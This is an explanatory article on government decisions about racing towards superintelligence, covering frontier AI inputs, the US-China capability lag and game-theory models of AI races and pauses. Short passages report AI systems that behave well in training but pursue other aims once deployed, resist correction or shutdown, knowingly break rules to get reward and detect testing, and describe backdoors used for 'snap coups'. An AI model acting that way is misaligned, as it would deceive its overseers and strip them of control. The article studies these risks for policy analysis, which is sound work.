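# National policy decisions that could shape how superintelligence emerges

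## What superintelligence is and which conditions a government can affect

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed human performance in nearly all intellectual work. A growing number of companies say they intend to build it, and some experts expect one of them to succeed within a few years. Whoever builds it will be subject to the laws of the country where they work, but they will use chips and knowledge that cross borders, and the effects will reach every other country.

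A government that wants its nation to survive the emergence of superintelligence can try to build it first, deny rivals the means to build it, restrain its own developers, threaten or sabotage a foreign project, talk to rivals, or sign an agreement with them. If it has no leading developer, it can act with other countries in the same position. A government can carry out some of these decisions alone, but others require foreign consent, or fail if a foreign government chooses to undo them.

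### Definitions

Most discussions start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as capable humans. Writers set the bar at different levels. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require parity with the most competent humans, and they note that a few writers think AGI has already arrived. Superintelligence (ASI) is more capable than AGI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, define it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", but this definition gives no way to tell when a system has met it.

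AGI matters to governments chiefly because of what could follow it. AI research is itself intellectual work, and once AI systems can do most of it, human researchers no longer set the pace. Better systems then design still better successors, in a process researchers call an intelligence explosion. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) describe how this could affect a race between states. If AI systems set the speed of progress, the developer with the best systems also improves fastest, so even a small initial lead could grow until nobody can close it. A shortage of chips or energy might slow the process, though people who expect the explosion reply that AI would also speed up chip design and production.

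A lead of that kind could bring a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in power large enough to dominate all rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of military superiority. Under "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its opponents, for instance with a cyberweapon that wrecks their critical infrastructure, but their nuclear deterrent would stay intact. A "strategic monopoly" would be fully decisive because it would also negate that deterrent, leaving rivals at its holder's mercy.

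Loss of control is the outcome in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot regain control. It could happen suddenly, through a system that had seemed cooperative, or gradually, as organisations hand one decision after another to systems that work faster and more cheaply than their staff.

The US government now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI"; Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reproduces the text. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the order gives "SI" the meaning that US law already gives to artificial intelligence. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* defines that term broadly, as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations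 or decisions for objectives that people have set, which arguably includes a spam filter. The legal meaning may yet change, because Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. Current models remain far from what scientists mean by the word, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) pointed out.

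### What frontier AI is made from

A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains the most capable models of its time. It needs specialised chips, electricity, money, researchers and algorithms. The chips and electricity provide compute, the processing capacity used to train and run models. Training uses all these inputs to produce model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has the weights can run the model.

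Governments have the most control over power stations and data centres because these stay where they are built. A government can license them, inspect them or switch them off. It also has to deal with local opposition. In a Quinnipiac University poll cited by Hindustan Times, 73% of respondents said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

Taiwan produces a large share of the most advanced chips, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare their strategic importance to that of uranium in the nuclear era. A government can block chip exports, but people can use chips remotely from another country. Chinese developers have rented capacity in data centres elsewhere in Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

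Money and researchers move lawfully unless a government stops them. Algorithms and weights are information, so a thief or a departing employee can take a copy while the originals stay in place. A developer may also publish its weights, and no government can then recall the copies. Through distillation, a developer can gain some of a stronger model's ability without access to its weights, by training its own model on the stronger model's outputs.

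National programmes therefore depend more on other countries than they appear to. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide the sources of Chinese capability into domestic ones (compute, talent and data) and American ones, which include smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage and returning researchers.

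### Five conditions of emergence

Superintelligence could arrive in very different circumstances. Five conditions capture most of what a government might want to change.

1. Who builds it. This covers both the country and the organisation. It matters most to people who believe that the builder will stay in control, since the builder then inherits the power. To those who expect the system to escape, the builder's nationality hardly counts.

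2. How many are building. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. More builders mean more chances that somebody proceeds where others would have stopped. A government can close projects on its own soil but must find indirect means against those abroad.

3. How fast. There are two speeds here, the time until AGI arrives and the time from AGI to superintelligence. If the later stage is slow, states and societies can adapt. An intelligence explosion would leave them little time.

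4. With how much care. Care means the time, money and talent that developers spend on making a system safe before they make it stronger. Unsafe AGI is quicker and easier to build than safe AGI, as Rendall and colleagues observe, so a builder in a hurry pays for caution in lost ground.

5. Under whose authority. Somebody will give the system its instructions, be it a company's board, a president, a general or an international body, and somebody else may or may not be able to overrule them. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which an engineer or an intruder hides a backdoor in the system and the people who control it no longer need to heed courts or voters.

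A state with frontier developers can immediately legislate on those developers' speed, care and authority, but not on who else builds superintelligence or how many do. These conditions affect one another. A government that slows its own companies gives them more time for care but may lose its place as the builder. It is hard to tell from today's rankings how much it would lose, which is why tilmanr and Schaeffer ask what the gap between the United States and China would look like if the Americans slowed down. Chinese progress that relies on Chinese chips and talent would continue, while progress that comes from copying American models should slow too.

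### The field at the end of 2026

The leading developers are American. In late November 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic had the strongest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that scores models across a wide range of tests. OpenAI, Google and Meta also ranked ahead of every Chinese competitor. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, are other leading Chinese developers.

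AI already does part of the work of AI research. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably visible in the crucial role that coding agents (AI systems that write and run software on their own) now play in AI engineering. On 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer pointed to recent updates that suggest shorter timelines than people had assumed, including an assessment by the evaluation group METR of how much AI has accelerated research and development at Anthropic.

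The Chinese lag and the open-weight lag are easy to confuse because many leading Chinese models are open-weight. The Chinese lag is the time by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, and it bears on who builds superintelligence. The open-weight lag is the time by which the best models with published weights trail the best models of any kind. It bears on how many actors could build superintelligence, since it is roughly how long a capability stays with its developer before anyone with enough compute can have it.

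Estimates from 2026 put the Chinese lag at about six to eight months. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April, as Inc. Russia reported. The research group Epoch AI later found a gap of six to seven months between GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware. The same article cites a September estimate by Mozilla that puts the open-weight lag at three to six months. The article's headline figure of up to nine months is a rough projection that starts from Mozilla's open-weight estimate and applies it to Chinese models, assuming that tighter chip rules and defences against distillation will be effective.

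*US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model only 3% behind the best US model in October, down from about 15% earlier in the year. That figure compares scores on one benchmark, LiveBench (81.1 against 83.4), and can't be converted into months. When several models score near the top of a test, a gap of a few points can represent a long delay.

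Such numbers may settle less than one would hope. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have shown Chinese models behind for a year while American commentators kept describing China as catching up. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough for the United States to slow down, nobody had a clear answer.

### Why governments see a matter of survival

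Hendrycks and colleagues consider a state that watches a rival rush towards superintelligence. If the rival succeeds and keeps control of it, the rival becomes a direct threat to the survival of its peers. If the rival loses control, it endangers every state, including itself. The watching state is in danger either way, even if it has no project of its own.

The prospect of a decisive advantage could also start a war before anyone has obtained it. States that feared a rival's rise have fought preventive wars in the past. Rendall and colleagues suggest this might not recur because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and because the United States and China would each be attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and visible signs of an intelligence explosion would greatly increase tensions.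 War could also start less deliberately. AI capability is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, so two governments could each believe that they would win. A race could also tempt a weaker power to let software decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

Loss of control differs from both because it can happen without a victor. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour, so they can see what a system does but largely don't know why. A system might therefore behave well in training and pursue other aims once deployed. Almost any aim is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a superintelligent system with the wrong aims would have reason to resist correction, even if it had no malice or consciousness. Rendall and colleagues note that current systems have knowingly broken rules to get reward, and that frontier models can often tell when someone is testing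 them.

Estimates of the risk of human extinction from loss of control differ so much that an average would mean little. Amadori and colleagues list figures from 0% (Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner) through 50% (Geoffrey Hinton, also a Turing Award winner) to above 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject). These are personal judgements with no frequency data behind them. But even a government that doubts the high figures has reason to care, because a risk of a few per cent would exceed most risks for which states keep armies.

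### Doubts that it is near, or that it would be decisive

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first builder of superintelligence to gain overwhelming power, while adherents of the extinction doctrine expect nobody to keep control of it. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over many human tasks while states, markets and the military balance remain recognisable.

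Many in this camp think that progress will be slower. LeCun has said that AGI will take years if not decades, and Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, has put it many decades away. They argue that larger versions of present systems will not reach AGI and that it is unclear what scientific breakthroughs are needed. However, Rendall and colleagues report that the expected time until AGI has fallen swiftly, though they do not report a consensus. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts estimated an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. The camp also includes people who expect faster progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both predict dramatic progress within years, but Amadori and colleagues place essays by both men in this camp because the essays describe a world of automated work in which the political order survives.

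The political scientist James Fearon makes the most careful case against a decisive advantage, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He uses "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence. He starts from the premise that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so a small state can deter a much larger one. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet nobody can safely invade it. To overcome this kind of deterrence, a state with superintelligence would need either a first strike that disarms its opponent or a nearly perfect defence.

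Fearon thinks both are very unlikely. A disarming strike must find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at about the same time. Thousands of steps have to go right, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation. If a strike took 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, all of them would work in about 37% of attempts. An attacker could add backups but could not find out beforehand whether they were enough. The defender also has cheap countermeasures, such as decoys and communications with no link to outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb delivered by a smuggler or an underwater drone.

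If that is right, a nuclear power that comes second has much less to fear than talk of a winner-takes-all race implies. But this does not apply to countries without nuclear weapons, because Fearon expects AGI to make armies more effective against them. He also worries a good deal that individuals and small groups might use AI to make biological weapons. He says he has no considered view on artificial agents that threaten security by themselves, so his argument gives no reason to worry less about loss of control. He also doubts that anyone can usefully define something people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat that is hard to conceive of is not necessarily improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine.

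In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller distinguishes strategic reality from what leaders believe. Even if a disarming strike is technically infeasible, a government that fears its rival is close to being able to launch one could still decide to attack first.

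## Why each state's best choice depends on the others

A government deciding whether to race towards superintelligence has to guess what its rivals will do. If they hold back, a national project may create an avoidable danger, but if they press on, holding back may leave the country powerless against whoever wins. Political scientists call the general problem a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, so they take similar steps.

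Game theorists analyse such situations by listing each player's choices and giving each player a payoff for every combination, a number for how much that player values the result. A combination is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Most of the argument about superintelligence concerns two games. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to joint defection. In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and defects only from fear that the other will.

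Two governments in a prisoner's dilemma will break a promise of restraint even if each is sure the other will keep it, so someone has to change the payoffs, for instance by punishing whoever races. In a trust dilemma, they will keep the promise as long as each has enough evidence that the other is keeping it.

### What more teams and more information do to risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that many later ones build on. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its probability of success, and if it fails there is a disaster. A team receives 1 if it succeeds,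 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The result assumes that precautions slow a team down. A team that lowers its safety level slightly improves its chance of overtaking a rival, and the extra danger matters only if it wins. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the teams settle on a safety level of μ/(e × n), where μ is the importance of skill relative to cutting corners, e is the enmity between teams, and n is the number of teams. If that figure is 1 or more, they choose complete safety. Safety therefore falls as enmity or the number of teams rises, and improves as skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

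Better information about capabilities can increase the danger. For two teams with full enmity and a μ of 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, a 33% risk if each knows only its own, and a 42% risk if both capabilities are public. A μ of 2 means that capability can change a team's score by up to twice as much as dropping every precaution would. With five teams, the risks are 60%, 67% and 67%. If the two teams are only half as hostile, the 33% and 42% fall to 19% and 23%.

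Public information is dangerous because a leader who sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. The leader's safety level is then its lead divided by the enmity between teams, so a narrow lead means few precautions. Extra teams can reduce the risk, however, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams then cut corners on safety, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

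This bears on whether governments should spy on foreign projects or publish estimates of who is ahead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* presents a later model that limits the earlier result. In this model, making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only in a very decisive race, where a small lead nearly determines who wins. In a less decisive race, the benefit of discovering that a rival is far away outweighs the harm of discovering that it is close. Nobody knows how decisive a race to superintelligence would be, so neither model settles whether estimates of how far China is behind should be public.

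### The prisoner's dilemma and its condition

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team races. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, examines whether two countries would choose to accelerate at all. Each country picks a baseline or an accelerated programme without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one of them will develop AGI and receive a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of developing it. If only one accelerates, the baseline country's chance is x, which is below 50%. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which accounts for loss of control, misuse and war between great powers.

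A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If the gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is greater, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the structure of a trust dilemma.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the change. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is a quarter, accelerating alone is worth an extra 2 before costs, and each country's payoffs are as follows.

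| Outcome for one country | If c is 1 | If c is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose baseline | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |

With a cost of 1, a country does better by accelerating, no matter what its rival does. With a cost of 3, it does better by staying at the baseline if its rival does too (a payoff of 6 rather than 5), but by accelerating if its rival accelerates (3 rather than 1).

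The second comparison always favours acceleration because Abraham and colleagues assume that one accelerating country brings the full harm c on everybody and a second adds nothing. A country whose rival has already accelerated can't make the world any safer by holding back, so it would only give up its chance of winning. They acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. The title of their report suggests a firmer result than the analysis supports, because they don't estimate A, B or c and so can't tell which of the two games the United States and China are playing.

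In a second version, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, earning something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. If each country sticks to one strategy, joint caution can last even when c is low, as long as it earns them enough more before AGI arrives than accelerating alone would. With the numbers above and a cost of 1, caution has to earn about 0.1 more per round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and 1 more if the chance is 50%. So an agreement to go slowly becomes harder to keep as AGI looks closer. It may also be optimistic to expect caution to earn more than acceleration at any stage, since AI companies compete to sell the strongest model.

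### The case for a trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) criticises the argument for racing to build superintelligence. For the sake of discussion, it accepts that argument's assumptions that superintelligence would give its first holder a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. If so, rivals have reason to attack a project before it succeeds, a system that escapes could defeat the state that built it, and whoever controls the system can ignore domestic checks on their power. A state with these fears would rather nobody built superintelligence, and would build it only because it expected a rival to.

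Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with four payoffs: 10 each if both states hold back, 1 each if both race, 2 for a state that races alone and 0 for a state that holds back alone. (Their printed table swaps the last two, which would make restraint the best choice even if the other state races, contradicting their text.) They conclude that verification, or checking that the other side complies, could support an agreement even if it were far from perfect.

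That conclusion depends on the numbers. With these payoffs, a state does better by choosing restraint if it thinks the chance that its rival is restrained is more than one in nine. If joint restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the chance would have to be better than even. The gap between 10 for joint restraint and 2 for racing alone reflects the claim that even a lone builder runs terrible risks. Those who believe that a careful lone builder would be fairly safe, and would then dominate everybody, would rank racing alone above joint restraint, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma again. The payoffs may also depend on who assigns them. Unchecked power at home is a danger to the nation, but officials who expect to hold that power may see it as less of one.

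In Katzke and Futerman's account, a government may build superintelligence even if it fears extinction. They imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. If the government considers Chinese dominance at least as bad as losing control, it will build.

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that arms control would be extremely unstable around the arrival of superintelligence because either side could easily break out of it. The commentator Hunter Ash later argued that nuclear deterrence offers no model, because a state can build nuclear weapons without using them, while building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. He added that a state that has paused has nothing to retaliate with, and concluded that deterrence fails unless the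 probability of doom is well above 50%.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, responds to both of them. In its model, both sides receive 0 if neither builds. A state that builds alone is certain to win, and if both build, each has an even chance. If the winner keeps control, it gains some amount and the other side loses the same amount. If the winner loses control, both sides suffer a much larger loss, which the essay calls Doom.

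A state that knows its rival has paused should pause too if the probability of Doom is greater than W/(W + D), where W is the gain from winning and D is the loss from Doom. If Doom is as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 50%, as Ash thought. It falls to 10% if Doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if Doom is 99 times as bad. The formula leaves out the harm of losing to the rival because a rival that has paused cannot win.

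A state has a reason to race if it merely hopes that its rival has stopped. The essay doesn't give a formula for how much trust a state needs before holding back, but its payoffs imply one. If Doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and has a probability of 20%, a state should hold back if it is more than 44% confident that its rival will. At a probability of exactly 10%, it would need complete certainty. So an agreement first becomes possible in theory at the essay's figure of 10%, but a workable one requires states to believe the risk is higher.

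According to the essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of Doom at 10% or more, but neither runs a government. A comment below the essay adds that a leader's private payoffs may differ from the nation's. An ageing leader could live almost indefinitely if superintelligence is built soon, but die if it isn't, which would make winning look far more valuable. The author replied that heads of companies may well be thinking this way, but people in government probably aren't.

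Whether a state should race then depends on how likely its rival is to race. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, though they quote President Trump as proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race. They think such certainty is implausible and point out that a state can influence what its opponent does. A government that announces a race to protect itself from a rival's project may give that rival a reason to start one.

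### When a pause serves a state's own interest

In the RAND model and in the 2026 essay, a state should always race if its rival is racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds circumstances in which a state should stop even if its rival continues. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe.

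Two states each choose to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs both states C. Four variables describe their situation:

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and economic size. A gap of 0 means parity.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
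- The cost of lost control, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be in comparison with the value of a safe win. It can exceed 1.
- Uncertainty, which Roussel and colleagues write as σ, determines how firmly capability and speed decide the winner. They describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the states always builds it.

Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins and none if a pausing state wins. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, between 38% and 51% of whom gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Median forecasts of extinction itself are closer to 5%, so 15% is one choice from a wide range of estimates.

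When both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−gap/σ)), where e is here the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). If the uncertainty, σ, is 0.1, this multiplies its odds by about 4.5, turning an even chance into an 82% chance.

The appendix gives the value of C above which pausing becomes the better choice. In both formulas, Q is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice.

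- Beside a pausing rival, pause if C > (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × Q − 1.
- Beside a racing rival, pause if C > (0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × Q − 1.

The thresholds in this table are calculations from those formulas and do not appear as numbers in the paper.

| Situation | Pause beside a pausing rival if C exceeds | Pause beside a racing rival if C exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
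| Parity, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Parity, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with a gap of 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 0 (always pauses) | 1.4 |
| Laggard with a gap of 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

When W is 1, a government values a safe win at 1, losing safely at 0 and a catastrophe at −C. If C is 1.6, the government considers the drop from defeat to catastrophe 1.6 times as large as the drop from victory to defeat. A government that regards subordination to its rival as nearly as bad as extinction has a C close to 0 and will race in almost any circumstances.

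The threshold is much higher when a rival is racing because pausing alone does little to reduce the risk when the two are evenly matched. The pausing state's chance of winning drops from 50% to 18%, while the overall risk of catastrophe falls only from 15% to about 12%.

Roussel and colleagues divide the possible outcomes into four worlds. In Preemption, both states race because each fears a rival's victory more than a catastrophe. At parity, with W at 1 and uncertainty at 0.1, Preemption occurs when C is below 1.6. When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in Trust, where a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. When C is above 8.9, they are in Safe Harmony, where each pauses without needing to trust the other.

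The remaining world, Subversion, requires one state to be ahead of the other. Suppose that C is 2 and the leader is 0.2 ahead, which gives it an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice. The leader then pauses whatever the laggard does, since it will probably win anyway and a race would only add danger. The laggard races because that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader's pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%, all of which comes from the laggard.

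Leaders act on what they believe about C, whatever its true value. Roussel and colleagues argue that these beliefs are shifting in favour of restraint. They cite public statements by leading researchers and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. They also cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety from the same year. Most of this evidence shows growing concern among researchers and voters, who don't make the decision. The executive order was better evidence of a government's beliefs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that there currently appears to be little room for a moratorium.

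### Which decisions move which variable

Governments can change several of these quantities, some of them alone and some only with help from the rival.

| Variable | Decisions that could move it | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | Funding a national project, denying a rival chips, guarding model weights | A wider gap makes the leader readier to pause and the laggard readier to race |
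| Winner's advantage | Sharing the benefits, joining projects together, leaving a rival's nuclear deterrent alone | A smaller advantage makes both states readier to pause |
| Perceived cost of lost control | Paying for safety research, publishing incidents, warning the rival about dangers | A higher cost makes both states readier to pause |
| Danger of racing | Imposing safety rules on domestic developers | Mixed |
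| Uncertainty | Few, since it depends mostly on the technology | More uncertainty makes both states readier to pause |

Decisions that widen the gap are the hardest to judge because their effect depends on how much both governments fear losing control (C). If C is 2, two equal states are in the Trust world and might manage a joint pause, but a gap of 0.2 rules that out because the laggard will race whatever the leader does. If C is 4, the same gap helps. The leader will pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard knows this and fears losing control enough to pause too. Export controls could therefore prevent a joint pause or secure one, and a government can't tell which from its lead alone.

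The winner's advantage is more straightforward, but one state alone has limited power over it. The leading state can promise to share the benefits or not to use its lead for conquest, but the promise changes the laggard's choice only if the laggard believes it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity in similar ways, by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims, all of which need a willing partner.

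In the formulas, domestic safety rules have a mixed effect on the incentive to pause. If rules in both countries cut the danger of racing from 15% to 5%, then at parity, with W at 1 and uncertainty at 0.1, the threshold for pausing beside a pausing rival rises from 1.6 to 2.9. A state has less reason to pause when racing is less dangerous. The threshold for pausing beside a racing rival falls from 8.9 to 5.2, because Roussel and colleagues assume that a safer racer is also slower, so a pausing state gives up less. Even when safety rules make a joint pause harder to achieve, they directly reduce the harm a race would do.

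The model leaves out some decisions, such as whether to attack a rival's project, even though the prospect of sabotage would make racing less attractive. Talks change the model's variables only if they persuade one side to reconsider C or W. Even without changing them, talks can decide the outcome in the Trust world, where the only obstacle to a joint pause is what each side expects of the other.

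### How far the model can be trusted

The thresholds look precise, but they depend on simplifications, several of which Roussel and colleagues list themselves.

The most important assumption in the formulas is that a pausing state keeps developing safely and can still win. If both states pause, one of them still eventually builds superintelligence, but without any risk. This is much more attractive than a moratorium that stops the work. If a pausing state had no chance of winning, no value of C would justify pausing beside a racing rival, because the rival's 15% risk would remain whatever the state did, and racing would at least offer a chance of victory. The same conclusion follows from the RAND model. A government that only slowed its developers, or could restart them quickly, would fall somewhere in between. So the strongest claim of Roussel and colleagues, that a state may do best to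 pause alone, applies to a slower and safer programme, not to a complete halt.

They also assume that both states agree on C. Suppose two equal states have W at 1 and uncertainty at 0.1, but one government puts C at 1 and the other at 5. The first will race whatever its rival does, because its C is below the threshold of 1.6. The second would pause if its rival did, but it would need a C above 8.9 to pause beside a racing one, so it races too. Convincing one's own leaders of the danger is therefore of limited use if the other side's leaders remain unconvinced, although a state with a clear lead might still pause alone.

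The game lasts one round, but in reality governments can pause now and race later. Roussel and colleagues expect pausing to be rational only until further safety work brings less benefit than overtaking the rival would. They also assume that the contest ends when one state builds superintelligence, though a loser that carried on could still cause a catastrophe with its own system. The 2026 essay makes the same assumption, but finds that relaxing it can make joint restraint the only stable outcome when the probability of Doom is high, because a state's own project then adds danger even if its rival wins.

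Roussel and colleagues defend including only two players by arguing that computing power and talent are highly concentrated. They expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium, as Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests.

The people who shape a state's decisions also have different interests. A president may be thinking about the next election, and a company about its investors. In a 2023 Time article, the researcher Katja Grace observed that whether Meta beats Microsoft may hardly matter to most people, though it matters very much to the researchers and investors involved. If those researchers and investors persuade a government that the country has the same stake in the race as they do, the government will base its policy on their payoffs instead of its own.

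### The unilateralist's curse

In all of these games, states harm each other because they want different things. Another problem would arise even if every government wanted the same thing and none cared about winning. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several agents who can each undertake an initiative that affects all the others. They show that when each agent cares only about the common good but acts on its own judgement, somebody will go ahead more often than is best for the group.

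Ordinary errors of judgement could lead a government to build superintelligence when it shouldn't. Suppose that building it would be a mistake, and that several governments each estimate the danger. Some will overestimate it and some will underestimate it. Even if the average estimate is right, the government with the lowest estimate can go ahead without the others. As more governments gain the ability to build superintelligence, it becomes more likely that at least one will badly underestimate the danger.

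To illustrate with invented numbers, if five states each had an independent 10% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one did would be 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). A state that ruled out its own project would reduce this only to 34%, because the other four could still go ahead. If it instead halved its own chance to 5% and persuaded the other four to do the same, the figure would fall to 23%. With ten states at 10% each, the chance that at least one went ahead would be 65%.

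Real governments do not decide independently, since they read much of the same research. If all five always reached the same verdict, the chance that any of them went ahead would be only 10%. Shared evidence about danger can therefore reduce the risk even if it doesn't change how cautious any single government is on average. Rivalry increases the risk, because a government that suspects another of preparing to build has a reason to move first.

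The usual remedy is a principle of conformity, under which an agent gives weight to what the others think before it acts. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that unilateral action has often turned out well, and that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle. This is a good reason not to make conformity a general rule, since requiring wide consent would have blocked many useful things. The objection is weaker for superintelligence, because people could usually correct unilateral mistakes in the past, but nobody could correct one that led to a loss of control.

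## Building it first as a national goal

A government that does not trust its rivals to hold back can try to reach superintelligence before they do. Companies in the United States and China are already working towards AGI, so the government doesn't need its own laboratory. It has to decide how much to speed these companies up, how to do it, and whether to leave them separate.

### How a state speeds up its developers

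The most familiar way for a government to help developers is to fund them through grants, contracts or investment funds. But a company with eager investors may need permits more than cash. A new data centre needs land, environmental approval and a connection to the power grid, and a delay in any of them leaves the chips idle. A government can shorten its reviews, offer its own land and stop old power stations from closing. It can also buy AI systems, which gives developers a reliable customer and the state early use of what they make. Lighter regulation frees developers' staff from compliance work, though some of that work may be needed to keep a system safe.

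A single state-led project would give the government the most control. Officials would choose the goal and direct the researchers and chips, and AI companies would become contractors or be absorbed into the project.

None of these measures amounts to racing by itself. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a state races if it makes decisions about frontier AI mainly to reach AGI before others. Such a state's priorities are to avoid anything that slows its own developers and to slow everyone else's.

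### What the United States has ordered and paid for

The best-known proposal for a national project is the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), a call for Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission advises Congress, and all 12 commissioners voted for the report.

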